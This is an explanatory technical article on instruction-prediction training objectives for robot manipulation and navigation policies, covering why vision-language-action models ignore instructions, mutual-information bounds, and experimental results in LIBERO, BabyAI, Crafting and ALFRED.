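# Instruction-prediction objectives for robot manipulation and navigation policies

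## Why a policy can ignore its instruction, and what a goal variable would be

An instruction-prediction objective is a term in a language-guided robot's training loss that penalises failure to recover the instruction from some part of the robot's policy or behaviour. The policy is the model that takes observations such as camera images, usually with an instruction, and outputs actions such as movements of an arm or mobile base. Researchers add such terms because a policy that receives instructions can learn to ignore them. If the images already show what the robot should do, the instruction is redundant during training. A policy that never learned to use it will appear to follow instructions until someone asks for a different task in the same room.

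Most of these policies learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and the recordings pair each camera view v with the action a that the person took and the instruction ℓ for the whole task. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ) over the recordings, where π is the policy. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective this way. The loss falls when the policy gives the person's action a higher probability, whichever part of the input it used, and no term measures whether the policy followed the instruction.

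A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that can already describe images and answer questions about them. Despite this pretraining, training on robot data works against instruction following. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *LA4VLA* that one demonstration can hold hundreds or thousands of image-action pairs but typically carries a single instruction. At each step, the image also often takes up ten to a hundred times as many input tokens as the instruction.

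Suppose every recording with a can on the kitchen counter and an open drawer below it shows the robot putting the can in the drawer and closing it. A policy can fit these recordings perfectly by learning to do the same whenever it sees a can and an open drawer. If that policy is told to leave the can alone and just close the drawer, it will still put the can away. A visual shortcut is a rule like this one, which picks the action from the scene alone because the scene usually reveals the task.

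Robots that move through buildings have the same problem. Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is the task of following a written route description through a building seen in images, and the model that turns the description into a route is called the follower. Suppose the instruction is "leave the bedroom, turn left at the stairs and stop by the sofa". The hallway has only one way forward, so every instruction calls for the same step there. At the stairs, the follower should have to use the instruction to choose a direction. But if every training route out of that bedroom turned left, the follower can turn left when it sees the stairs, without using the word "left".

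### How much the demonstrations leave for language to explain

Information theory gives the problem a precise form. The entropy of the instruction measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about which instruction the robot will get:

H(ℓ) = −Σ p(ℓ) log₂ p(ℓ)

Ten equally likely instructions give log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, and a single certain one gives zero. The conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after a look at the scene. Mutual information is the drop in entropy that a second quantity brings about, so I(ℓ; a) = H(ℓ) − H(ℓ | a) is how much the action reveals about the instruction. Conditional mutual information counts only what the action reveals beyond the scene:

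I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v)

The last term is the entropy of a choice among instructions and cannot fall below zero. Dropping it leaves a ceiling:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

In the can-and-drawer recordings, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so the instruction adds no information about the demonstrated actions beyond what the visual observation already provides. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to explain why VLAs ignore instructions, and calls the condition information collapse. The paper attributes it to how people collect robot data. An operator repeats one task in one fixed scene, so a cabinet in view almost always appears with the instruction "open the cabinet".

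Mutual information is symmetric, so I(ℓ; a | v) also equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ). For discrete actions, and with logarithms to the same base, H(a | v) is the lowest average behaviour-cloning loss that any policy can reach without the instruction, and H(a | v, ℓ) is the lowest that any policy can reach with it. The difference is how much the instruction lowers the best achievable loss, which is zero where the scene fixes the task.

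Lian and colleagues go further and claim that the collapse prevents the model from learning any dependence of action on instruction beyond what the scene supplies. That seems too strong. When the gain is zero, a policy that relies on the instruction and a policy that relies on the scene can achieve the same loss. Which one training produces depends on factors the inequality does not cover, such as which input the pretrained network can already use.

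The ceiling can also be far too high. If ten operators describe the can-and-drawer task in ten different wordings, H(ℓ | v) rises to 3.3 bits, but the action still reveals nothing about the wording, so I(ℓ; a | v) stays at zero. Language becomes necessary when the same scene has a second task, not just more wordings of the first.

### Policies trained without any instruction

To test how well a policy can perform using the scene alone, Lian and colleagues trained an existing VLA design, Qwen3VL-4B-GR00T, with the instruction hidden. They used three simulated benchmarks. RoboCasa is a large simulation of everyday tasks in realistic kitchens. LIBERO is a collection of manipulation tasks designed to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. SimplerEnv imitates common real-robot set-ups, and its scores correlate strongly with performance on the physical robots, according to *Chain of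 World* (2026).

On 24 RoboCasa tasks, the policy without language succeeded in 44.6% of trials (44.7% in the paper's tables), against 47.8% for the same design with instructions. Success rate here and below means the share of trials that meet the benchmark's goal condition. The small gap rests on a baseline that Lian and colleagues took from published results and did not rerun, and the average hides large differences between tasks. Putting a bottle in a cabinet went better without language, 70% against 46%. Moving an object from a plate to a bowl went much worse, 26% against 60%, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance even at 50 trials per task. The instruction therefore probably affects what the policy does on some of these tasks.

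LIBERO allows a cleaner comparison because its suites differ in what the instruction adds. In *LIBERO* (2023), the robot must put a bowl on a plate in all ten Spatial tasks, each Object task has a different target object, and the ten Goal tasks share the same objects and layout and differ only in what the robot should do. The Long suite has ten longer tasks in varied scenes. Lian and colleagues trained one policy on all four suites and ran 500 trials on each.

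| LIBERO suite | Does the scene identify the task? | Success with instruction | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Yes | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | Yes | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | Yes | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | No, one scene serves ten tasks | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The same network, trained once, grasps and places objects competently on three suites without an instruction, so its collapse on Goal is unlikely to come from weak motor skill or from general damage caused by hiding the text. Its score of 9.8% on Goal is about what a policy would get if it carried out one of the ten tasks every time, whatever the request.

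The third experiment is weaker evidence. A policy trained without language on two large collections of real-robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with language. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, though the first is more than 50% higher. On SimplerEnv, the policy without language scored close to 0%, while the same design with instructions reaches 55.2%. These results may be as much evidence that language is useful in varied data as that policies tend to take the shortcut.

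### Policies that had the instruction and did not use it

Training a policy without instructions shows how well it can do from the scene alone, but not whether a policy trained with instructions uses them. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested the latter in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, using OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with seven billion parameters. They kept the starting scene fixed, swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible there, and recorded which task the robot completed. On LIBERO-Goal, it did the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes. On LIBERO-Object, it did so in only 0 to 1% and did the scene's usual task in nearly all the rest. A single policy trained on all four LIBERO suites did the new task in 98% of Goal episodes and 0% of Object episodes, so the same weights can follow the instruction in one kind of scene and ignore it in another. When given gibberish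 on LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT defaulted to one task, such as turning on the stove, which matched the requested task in 10 to 13% of episodes, close to the 9.8% for the policy trained without instructions.

Redundancy alone does not determine whether a policy ignores its instruction. In the same experiments, a second VLA, π0.5, obeyed the swapped instruction on LIBERO-Object in 28% of episodes, did the scene's own task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. The redundant instruction still had some influence after training, enough to disrupt the behaviour when it conflicted with the scene. Xie and Alanwar also tried to create a shortcut by painting a coloured square, keyed to the task, into every training image for LIBERO-Goal, so that the image now identified the task. The fine-tuned policy still followed a conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes and ignored the square. They attribute this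 to the language pathway, which was pretrained in the base model and already fitted the data, so the square added nothing. The loss does not favour either of two sufficient cues, so the policy relies on the one that was easier to use when training began. In most kitchen scenes that is likely to be the layout, which the vision encoder represents from the outset.

The image can also make a policy act against its instruction. Lin and colleagues trained a small VLA on short movements such as "lower the object downward toward the target", then changed the image while keeping the sentence fixed. With the matching image, 98% of predicted movements went in the instructed direction, compared with 63% with no image and 35% with an image from the opposite movement. Guessing would give 50%.

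Even on LIBERO-Goal, where the instruction plainly matters, policies seem to use it mainly to select a demonstrated behaviour. When the wording of a Goal instruction changes, the policies in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) select other behaviours from the demonstrations, including some that do not satisfy the request. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, similarly conclude from the benchmark literature that most VLAs treat an instruction as a label for a known task. On LIBERO-PRO, a harder variant of LIBERO, a new instruction can name a different object that is also in the scene. They report that two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, never succeed on such instructions, and that π0.5 succeeds 0 or 1% of the time, depending on the suite. Sensitivity to language is therefore a poor measure of understanding. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026)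 finds that empty and directional instructions strongly affect π0.5 and a second model, GR00T N1.7, but that both are relatively unaffected when the instruction refers to an object that does not exist.

### Three requirements for a goal variable

A remedy ought to leave something inside the policy that stands for the task and steers the robot. Call it a goal variable, g. It might be a vector of activations, a discrete skill code or the states of a few tokens. To earn the name it has to meet three requirements:

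1. The task can be read from g. A decoder that receives g names the instructed task, on trials outside the decoder's own training set.
2. The action depends on g. With the scene held fixed, a change in g changes what the robot does.
3. Setting g to another task produces that task's behaviour. If an experimenter overwrites g with the value it takes under a different instruction ℓ′, and ℓ′ is possible in the present scene, the robot carries out ℓ′ with the objects where they now stand.

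The third requirement is stricter than the second. Scrambling g might make the arm freeze, which would prove that the action depends on g but give little evidence that g carries a task that could be swapped for another.

The first can hold without the other two, as the can-and-drawer policy shows. Suppose its hidden state has two blocks, s computed from the image and t computed from the sentence, and its last layer computes the action from s alone, with zero weight on t. A classifier trained on t will identify the instruction every time, so the instruction is decodable. But if we replace t with the block for "leave the can", the arm still puts the can away, so the instruction has no effect on the action.

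Trained policies can come close to this. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that a linear classifier on the late layers of each of five VLAs identified the category of the prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet one of the five, OpenVLA-OFT, kept a 96% success rate on LIBERO-Object with an empty prompt, against 100% with the correct one. The match with the constructed case is imperfect because the classifier identified only the kind of prompt, not the task. On LIBERO-Goal, however, the empty prompt cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98% to 12%. Whether the action depends on the instruction is therefore partly determined by the scene, so a claim that a policy has a goal variable should specify the scenes in which it holds.

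When the scene determines the task, meeting the first requirement is almost no evidence that the policy uses its instruction. The instruction is then a function of v, so any internal state that records the scene in enough detail also determines the instruction, and a decoder can identify the task from that state even if the instruction never affected it. A training term that only requires the instruction to be readable from the state can be satisfied in the same way.

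## What an instruction-prediction loss does to a policy

An instruction-prediction loss adds a decoder q to training. The decoder receives a quantity x from the policy or its behaviour, such as a hidden state, a skill code or a sequence of actions, and assigns a probability to each possible instruction. The loss is the average of −log q(ℓ | x, v) over the training data, so it falls when the decoder gives more probability to the instruction ℓ that belongs to the recording. The loss's effect on the policy depends on what x is and whether training can change x.

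### The bound behind the loss

The link between this loss and mutual information comes from Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, who studied how to send as much information as possible through a noisy channel. Start from the definition of conditional mutual information, with x in place of the action:

I(ℓ; x | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | x, v)

The last term requires the true probability p(ℓ | x, v), which is out of reach when x is the hidden state of a large network. The decoder's q can stand in for it. The average of log p − log q under p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, and it is never negative. The decoder's loss is therefore at least as large as H(ℓ | x, v), which gives a lower bound on the information:

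I(ℓ; x | v) ≥ H(ℓ | v) + E[log q(ℓ | x, v)]

E is an average over instructions, scenes and values of x, and the right-hand side is the entropy of the instruction minus the loss. Barber and Agakov's version has no v. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, used a conditional version, in which a decoder uses an agent's start and end states to infer which of its behaviours the agent chose.

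*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that the gap between the two sides is exactly the average KL divergence between the true posterior and q, so the bound is tight when the two are equal. Training can therefore lower the loss in two ways. If x stays fixed and only the decoder improves, the gap narrows but the mutual information doesn't change. If x changes as well, the mutual information can rise, although x may also just become easier for this particular decoder to read. Barber and Agakov alternate between the two updates, while neural network training usually makes both at once.

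One cannot tell from the loss alone how much information x carries, because the bound also contains H(ℓ | v). The loss would be near zero if x carried the instruction perfectly, but also if every scene had only one task. Poole and colleagues note that the entropy term is often unknown, though one can still compare two representations without it, since the term is the same for both.

Many decoders do not receive v. The inequality still holds for them because q can ignore an input, but subtracting the loss from H(ℓ) instead of H(ℓ | v) also counts what the scene reveals about the instruction. For example, if the 40 tasks in the four LIBERO suites are equally frequent and only the ten Goal tasks share a scene, the instruction has log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of entropy, of which the image alone supplies about 4.5. A decoder could recover all 4.5 from a state that describes only the image, so only the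 remaining 0.8 bits could show that the instruction affected the state.

### How many bits there are to gain

Suppose one kitchen scene has two equally likely tasks, to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. One bit is available. A decoder gives 90% probability to its answer on every trial and is right on 90% of them, so it is calibrated. Its average loss is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

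and x therefore carries at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. So 90% accuracy, which sounds close to complete, guarantees only about half of the available information.

The bound depends heavily on the decoder's calibration. If the same decoder is still right 90% of the time but always assigns its answer 99% probability, the bound drops to 0.32 bits. At 99.99% it is −0.33 bits, which is useless because mutual information cannot be negative. Barber and Agakov got a small number of negative bounds in practice and left them out of one of their plots. Scoring a decoder on its own training examples can instead make x look more informative than it is, because the decoder may have memorised the answers.

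Suppose there are 100 equally frequent scenes, of which 95 have one task each and five have two equally likely tasks. The average information available is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits per episode. A decoder given only the scene identifies the task in the 95 scenes and guesses in the other five, so it is right 97.5% of the time. Adding x can improve its accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

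Because mutual information is symmetric, the instruction can also lower the best achievable imitation loss by at most 0.05 bits per episode. Using language therefore reduces the behaviour-cloning loss only slightly on such data, and the reduction is concentrated in one episode out of twenty. An extra loss term can have a larger weight, which may help training find a solution that uses language, but it does not add ambiguous scenes to the data.

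### Where the gradient goes

Training changes only those weights through which the loss has a gradient, and this depends on where x comes from.

| What the decoder reads | What the loss can train | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| A state that has not received the instruction | Decoder and observation encoder | The action head, and the limit that the scene sets |
| A state that has received the instruction | Decoder and the encoder of scene and instruction | The action head |
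| Demonstrated actions | Decoder | The policy |
| The policy's own actions | Decoder and the whole policy, given a differentiable path or a reward | The demonstrations |

Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2023), in *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation through Instruction Prediction*, train a state without showing it the instruction. An encoder turns observations into a state z, an action head predicts the next action from z, and a decoder predicts the current step, such as "open the door". In simplified notation, the total loss is

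L = −Σ log π(a | z) − λ Σ log q(ℓ | z)

where λ sets the weight of instruction prediction. Both terms send gradients into the encoder. The agent may still receive a goal in words, such as the final state it should bring about, but it never receives the step-by-step instructions, and the decoder can be removed after training.

*Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder that selects a discrete skill code from the current state and the instruction. A decoder must then recover an embedding of the instruction from the sequence of codes. The error is a squared distance instead of a log-probability, but the two are equivalent up to constants if q is a Gaussian with fixed variance. The later policy updates don't use this decoder. Its loss trains the encoder to select codes that identify the instruction,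 and a separate imitation loss has to train the action model to use them.

When the decoder is trained on demonstrated actions, the gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's weights is zero, because recorded actions don't depend on those weights. For the same reason, I(ℓ; a | v) is a fixed property of the dataset. The trained decoder can still be used to estimate how much the demonstrations reveal about their instructions, or as a speaker that writes instructions for unlabelled routes. If the decoder shares layers with the policy, the loss does change those layers, but it affects the policy's features only as a side effect.

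The policy's own actions change with its weights, but the policy usually samples them, and sampling interrupts the gradient. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) by convention treats the gradient of any sampling operation as zero, so ordinary backpropagation from the decoder through a sampled action token would leave the policy unchanged. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways around this.

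For a continuous action, the policy can compute a mean μ(v, ℓ) and add noise that does not depend on its weights. The action is then a differentiable function of μ, so the decoder's gradient passes through the action into the policy. This pathwise derivative requires every step between the policy and the decoder to be differentiable. That is easy if the decoder takes the actions as input, but hard if it takes the camera images that follow, because gradients cannot be computed through the physical world. *Complex Skill Acquisition Through Simple Skill Imitation Learning* (Pasula, 2020) used a learned dynamics model for this purpose, so that a simulated humanoid's generated movements could carry information about a code for the skills that composed them.

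The alternative treats the decoder's output as a reward. For a given instruction and scene, and with the decoder held fixed, the gradient with respect to the policy's weights is

∇E[log q(ℓ | a, v)] = E[log q(ℓ | a, v) ∇log π(a | v, ℓ)]

This score-function estimator makes actions more probable in proportion to how well the decoder recovers the instruction from them. It works with discrete actions and needs no model of the environment, but its estimates are noisy. The variance often grows linearly with the number of sampled quantities, according to Schulman and colleagues, and a robot episode can have hundreds of actions. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) still describes the estimator as unbiased but potentially high in variance.

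Gregor and colleagues use log q − log p as the reward, where p is the prior probability of choosing that behaviour. In the bowl scene, a correct answer at 90% confidence gives a reward of log₂ 0.9 + 1 ≈ 0.85 bits, and a wrong one gives log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ −2.32. The average is 0.53 bits, which equals the bound. When p is fixed, the action does not affect log p, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can reduce the noise.

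A policy with computable action probabilities may not need a decoder. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to solve mathematics problems in several distinct ways, each with a strategy number z in the prompt. Its reward is based on the ratio of a response's probability under the z that produced it to its average probability over all the strategy numbers. For a robot policy with a short list of possible instructions, one could compute the same ratio exactly by evaluating the probability of the recorded actions once under each instruction.

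### What the scene alone can supply

If x is a function of the scene v, x = f(v), then it can be computed from v and adds no information about the instruction ℓ beyond what v provides. So I(ℓ; x | v) = 0, regardless of the encoder's size or the loss weight. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t.

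Yet the loss on a scene-only state usually falls during training. Xu and colleagues explain how this is possible using an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text, although a reader with limited computing power can predict far more after decryption. They define usable information relative to a fixed family of decoders, so computation can increase the amount that is usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise notes that a computed feature creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. An instruction-prediction loss on a scene-only state therefore trains the encoder to make the likely task easier to predict from the image.

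Hejna and colleagues use the loss to make the next step explicit in the agent's state, which could help the agent plan because it has to work out that step by itself. The same effect could be a problem for a robot that should obey a person. In the can-and-drawer recordings, the loss rewards features that predict the task from the scene. The visual shortcut uses these same features, so the loss could make it stronger.

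The inequality needs some care once the robot starts to move. Halfway through an episode, the gripper may be holding the bowl above the stove, which reveals the instruction because the demonstrator followed it. A state computed from that image carries information about ℓ that the opening scene lacks, though none beyond what the images so far contain. A decoder can therefore score well on late frames even if the policy never received an instruction. The opening frame is much better for detecting an effect of language, because no movement has yet revealed the task.

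### A copied instruction

Once the encoder receives the instruction, the bound allows x to carry all of H(ℓ | v). Often the easiest way to achieve this is to copy the instruction into a part of the state that the action head ignores, like block t in the can-and-drawer policy. The decoder can then predict the instruction from t with the minimum loss of zero. In the bowl scene, the state carries the full bit and the actions carry none, so the instruction has no effect on what the policy does.

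More training on the instruction-prediction loss does not help. Its gradient reaches the encoder that produces t but not the action head's weights on t, and it vanishes when the loss reaches zero. Only the imitation loss can change those weights.

The design that Hejna and colleagues use for fully observed environments could allow this kind of split. The action head reads only a summary token, while the decoder reads every token, so the features that predict the instruction need not be in the summary token. They may still be there, however, because the tokens exchange information in every layer and both losses train those layers.

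Giving the decoder only what the action head receives helps only partly, because that input can still contain information about the instruction that doesn't affect the action. If a linear layer maps a state of 1,000 numbers to an arm command of seven, at least 993 independent directions in the state have no effect on the command. A label for one of ten tasks easily fits in these directions, and the decoder can read it from them.

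The data-processing inequality gives the general rule. If the instruction can influence the action only through the state h, then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ I(ℓ; h | v)

The action can carry no more information about the instruction than the state does. An instruction-prediction loss on the state can increase how much the state carries, which may be necessary if the policy loses the instruction early, for instance in a narrow encoder. But nothing in the loss requires the action to carry nearly as much of this information as the state does.

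### Swapped tasks

If the decoder takes the policy's own actions as input, the policy can't just copy the instruction through, because the instruction has to affect what the robot does. But the robot can still do the wrong thing. Suppose the policy puts the bowl on the stove when told to use the drawer, and in the drawer when told to use the stove. The actions identify the instruction perfectly, so I(ℓ; a | v) is one bit, the maximum for two instructions. A decoder trained on these actions learns the reversed pairing and reaches zero loss. With ten tasks, there are 10! = 3,628,800 one-to-one pairings of instructions with behaviours, and only one is correct, although all have the same mutual information.

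Ten different twitches of the gripper that accomplish no task would also work, as long as the decoder can distinguish them, and a policy and decoder trained together can learn such an arbitrary mapping from instructions to movements. This is harder with a decoder trained only on demonstrations and then frozen. That decoder associates the stove movement with the stove instruction, so it gives the swapped policy a very low reward. But its predictions are reliable only for actions that resemble the demonstrations, and a policy that maximises the reward may move away from them.

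The effect on the policy also depends on which part of the behaviour the decoder receives. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) compares several methods, including one that decodes from the final state of a trajectory and another that decodes from every state along it. A robot arm has to grasp a bowl before putting it in the drawer or on the stove, and a good policy makes the same grasping movement in both cases. A reward for decodability at every step would encourage the policy to grasp the bowl differently for each instruction, even though the task doesn't require it. A decoder that receives only the final scene avoids this problem, but it provides only a single reward for a long sequence of actions.

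### What imitation repairs

Instruction prediction almost always accompanies an imitation loss or some other measure of correct behaviour. Shah and colleagues likewise add their information reward to a reward for correct answers. Even with both rewards, results on grade-school mathematics problems were mixed. The chance that at least one of several attempts was right rose by about 3% for two models and fell for a third.

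Imitation loss resolves both counterexamples when the demonstrations contain both tasks in the same scene. If we count only the choice between drawer and stove, a policy that ignores the instruction gives each task 50% probability and has an imitation loss of 1 bit per episode. A policy that swaps the tasks with 99% confidence has a loss of −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits, while the correct policy at the same confidence has a loss of about 0.01 bits. The swapped and correct policies carry equal information about the instruction, so any positive weight on the imitation loss favours the correct one.

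The imitation loss also requires information that instruction prediction can leave out. For example, a state might identify the instruction as "bowl on stove" without recording where the bowl is. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning without instructions. It proves that two popular information objectives can produce states that are insufficient for the best policy, even under mild assumptions.

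In the other 95 scenes, imitation does not train the policy to use the instruction. The recordings contain only one instruction per scene, so no term in the loss depends on what the policy would do there under a different one. A policy can minimise both losses in these scenes by copying the instruction into a part of its state that the action head does not read and acting from the image alone. This weakens the case for adding instruction prediction to a fixed dataset, because imitation already rewards the use of language in ambiguous scenes and neither loss requires it in the rest. The added term might still help if it makes the instruction easier for the action head to use in the five ambiguous scenes and the policy then uses it in the others too. Experiments would have to test this, since the bound does not cover how a network generalises.

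Training on the policy's own actions removes the dataset's limit on which instructions appear in each scene, because the experimenter can choose them. Gregor and colleagues did something similar in a grid world. They drew one of 30 behaviour codes at random in each episode, which made log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits available regardless of how predictable past behaviour was. If a robot in each of the 100 kitchen scenes received either of two feasible instructions with equal probability, the available information would rise from 0.05 bits to 1. But 95 of those scenes have no demonstration of the second task, so imitation cannot correct a swap there, and the policy depends entirely on a decoder that learned what the task looks like in other kitchens.

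## Predicting the instruction from the policy's hidden state

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) used an early version of this loss to train an agent that had to learn what words meant while it learned to move. They put the agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it a single word, such as "ladder" or "striped", that described only one of them. The agent received a reward of 1 for walking up to the right object and −1 for choosing the wrong one. It had no demonstrations to learn from, so it could take up to 300 steps without any feedback.

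To provide feedback at every step, Hermann and colleagues also trained the agent to predict the instruction word from the current camera image. The agent's vision network processes the image, and an extra layer compresses the result to 128 numbers. The network then scores every word in the vocabulary by comparing these numbers with the word's embedding, which the agent also uses to read its instructions. The loss is the negative log probability of the real instruction word. Its gradient reaches the vision network and the word embeddings, but not the recurrent network that chooses actions.

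The image does not show which of the two objects the agent should fetch, but the loss can still make words easier to use. When the word is "ladder", the room always contains a ladder, while the other object varies. Over many episodes, training therefore ties the embedding of "ladder" to the visual features of ladders, so the action network probably has less to learn about which words go with which objects.

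With reinforcement learning alone, the agent learned nothing even after millions of episodes. The fastest learner added word prediction and three other tasks: predicting the next image, predicting rewards and re-estimating the value of stored experience. The agent clearly needed more frequent feedback, but this comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of word prediction. Some of the benefit may be unrelated to language. In another experiment, agents that already knew two words learned twenty new ones notably faster than agents that started from scratch, and Hermann and colleagues conclude that much of the early learning is visual and motor.

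Objects and words were random, so an agent that ignored its instruction would have earned nothing on average. The rooms and the reward therefore forced the trained agent to use the instruction; the word-prediction loss did not. Robot demonstrations rarely guarantee that a policy has to use its instruction.

### Predicting the next step of a plan

Hejna and colleagues replaced the single word with a full sentence and the reward with demonstrations. Their main test is BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, keys and locked doors in which the agent sees only part of the grid. Each mission has a goal stated in words. The demonstrations came from a planning program that Hejna and colleagues modified to also write out each step, such as "open the grey door".

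The action head and the instruction decoder share an encoder, which is trained by both of their losses. In BabyAI, the encoder is a transformer that reads the goal and the observations so far and produces a state for each time step. The action head is a single layer. The decoder is a small transformer that predicts the current instruction word by word, and its loss has a weight λ of 0.7.

A mask hides later states from the decoder. Without it, the decoder could recognise "open the door" from a later view of the open door, and training would do less to make the encoder represent the step in advance. With 50,000 demonstrations, removing the mask lowered success from 70.3% to 50.1%, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the unmasked runs had a standard deviation of 12 points. The paper is inconsistent about which states the mask hides. Its formula gives the decoder only states from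 before the step begins, while its text also allows states during the step. If states during the step are included, the decoder can partly identify the step from the agent's movements, so the loss would train recognition as well as planning.

After training, the policy runs without the decoder. Because the step instructions are targets and never inputs, the encoder can't simply copy them. The goal is an input, however, and it can give away much of the steps. Hejna and colleagues measured this by training a decoder to predict the steps from the goal text alone. In BabyAI it got 86.4% of the words right, compared with 92.4% when it also received the observations. Much of this is grammar, since the decoder sees the earlier words of each sentence, but some of it comes from the goal. (LangForce builds a related control into training, using the scene instead of the goal.)

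They also tested what happens when copying is possible, by making the decoder predict the goal text that the policy already receives. With 50,000 demonstrations, this raised success only from 40.2% to 43.5%, while predicting the unseen steps raised it to 70.3%. With 25,000 demonstrations, goal prediction made no difference. One would expect these results if the network simply passed the goal through to the decoder, but nobody checked the hidden states for a copy of it.

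### Results in BabyAI, Crafting and ALFRED

Hejna and colleagues tested each BabyAI policy on 500 unseen missions at the hardest level, BossLevel. Both columns use the same transformer.

| Demonstrations | Success without instruction prediction | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 37.3% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 39.9% | 55.4% |
| 50,000 | 40.2% | 70.3% |
| 100,000 | 48.4% | 78.6% |
| 200,000 | 68.7% | 81.8% |

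The last two rows come from one training run each and the others from two. The loss helps little when demonstrations are very scarce, and its advantage shrinks again when they are plentiful. In between, it greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Training on 50,000 demonstrations with step instructions gave slightly better results than training on 200,000 without them.

Other additions to the same transformer achieved much less with 50,000 demonstrations. Predicting future actions instead of instructions gave 37.0%, and a self-supervised objective on the observations gave 45.8%. Encoding the goal with GPT-2, a pretrained language model, gave 47.6%, so better encoding of the goal text is unlikely to explain the result.

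Only some of the demonstrations need step instructions as labels, because the unlabelled ones can still train the encoder through the action loss. In BabyAI, labelling half of 50,000 demonstrations gave 68.6% success, almost as high as labelling all of them. Labelling half of 25,000 gave 50.3%, about ten points more than 50,000 demonstrations without labels, so labelling 12,500 demonstrations raised success more than collecting another 25,000 unlabelled ones.

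The gains were smaller in Crafting, a game in which the agent makes a requested item in one to five steps, with step instructions written by people. The loss raised success from 70.1% to 74.8% with 1,100 demonstrations and from 69.4% to 75.2% with 2,200, but made no difference with 3,300 or 5,000. Even these two gains are uncertain, because the standard deviations across four runs were about three to five points. The loss also made no difference in ALFRED, a simulation of household tasks in which the agent sees through a camera. With 42,000 demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 28.3% of trials without the loss and 28.5% with it.

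Hejna and colleagues conclude that instruction prediction helps when a task needs several steps that the goal doesn't specify. In BabyAI, with 50,000 demonstrations, the gain was 2.4 points on GoTo, where the agent only has to find an object, 13.7 on the harder SynthLoc and 30.1 on BossLevel. In ALFRED, a decoder could predict 96.9% of the instruction words from the goal alone, which left little for the policy to learn from the loss. Hejna and colleagues suggest checking how well the goal predicts the instruction before training with the loss.

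But a low score on the check doesn't guarantee a gain. In Crafting with 3,300 demonstrations, the goal alone predicted only 53.8% of the words, and adding observations raised this to 65.1%. This was the largest gap of the three environments, yet success stayed at 74.5%. Hejna and colleagues attribute this to the game having only fourteen training tasks, so more data soon stops improving performance. On five-step items, the loss didn't help at any dataset size, probably because only one training task had five steps.

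### Better plans are not obedience

Suppose a BabyAI agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door. A hidden state from which "pick up the key" is easy to predict can help the agent, because the goal does not mention a key. If a person then asks for a box in the same room instead, the agent must also drop its plan for the ball. Features that help with planning could make the agent better at reaching whichever object it pursues without making it more likely to switch to the box when asked.

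The small gain on GoTo suggests that the loss mainly improves planning. GoTo comes closest to testing only whether the agent goes to the object named in the goal, and the transformer without instruction prediction already succeeded in 88.6% of GoTo missions. An agent that succeeds in 70% of BossLevel missions can't be ignoring the goal altogether, since those missions also require it. But the goal and the grid change together in the test missions, and no experiment compares agents with and without the loss when only the goal changes and the grid and starting position stay fixed.

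There is some evidence that the features reach the action head. When the agent sees the whole BabyAI grid, the policy uses the summary-token design from the previous section, so the action head might not have had access to the useful features. But with 50,000 demonstrations, the loss raised success from 41.4% to 73.4%, though only in a single run, so something it taught the encoder must have affected the actions. This does not show that the predicted step is a goal variable, because nobody tested whether replacing the state for "pick up the key" with the state for another possible step would make the agent do that step instead.

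The decoder's accuracy is also a poor indicator of the policy's behaviour. When the number of demonstrations increased from 12,500 to 50,000, the decoder's accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 91.2%, while the policy's success rate rose from 39.4% to 70.3%.

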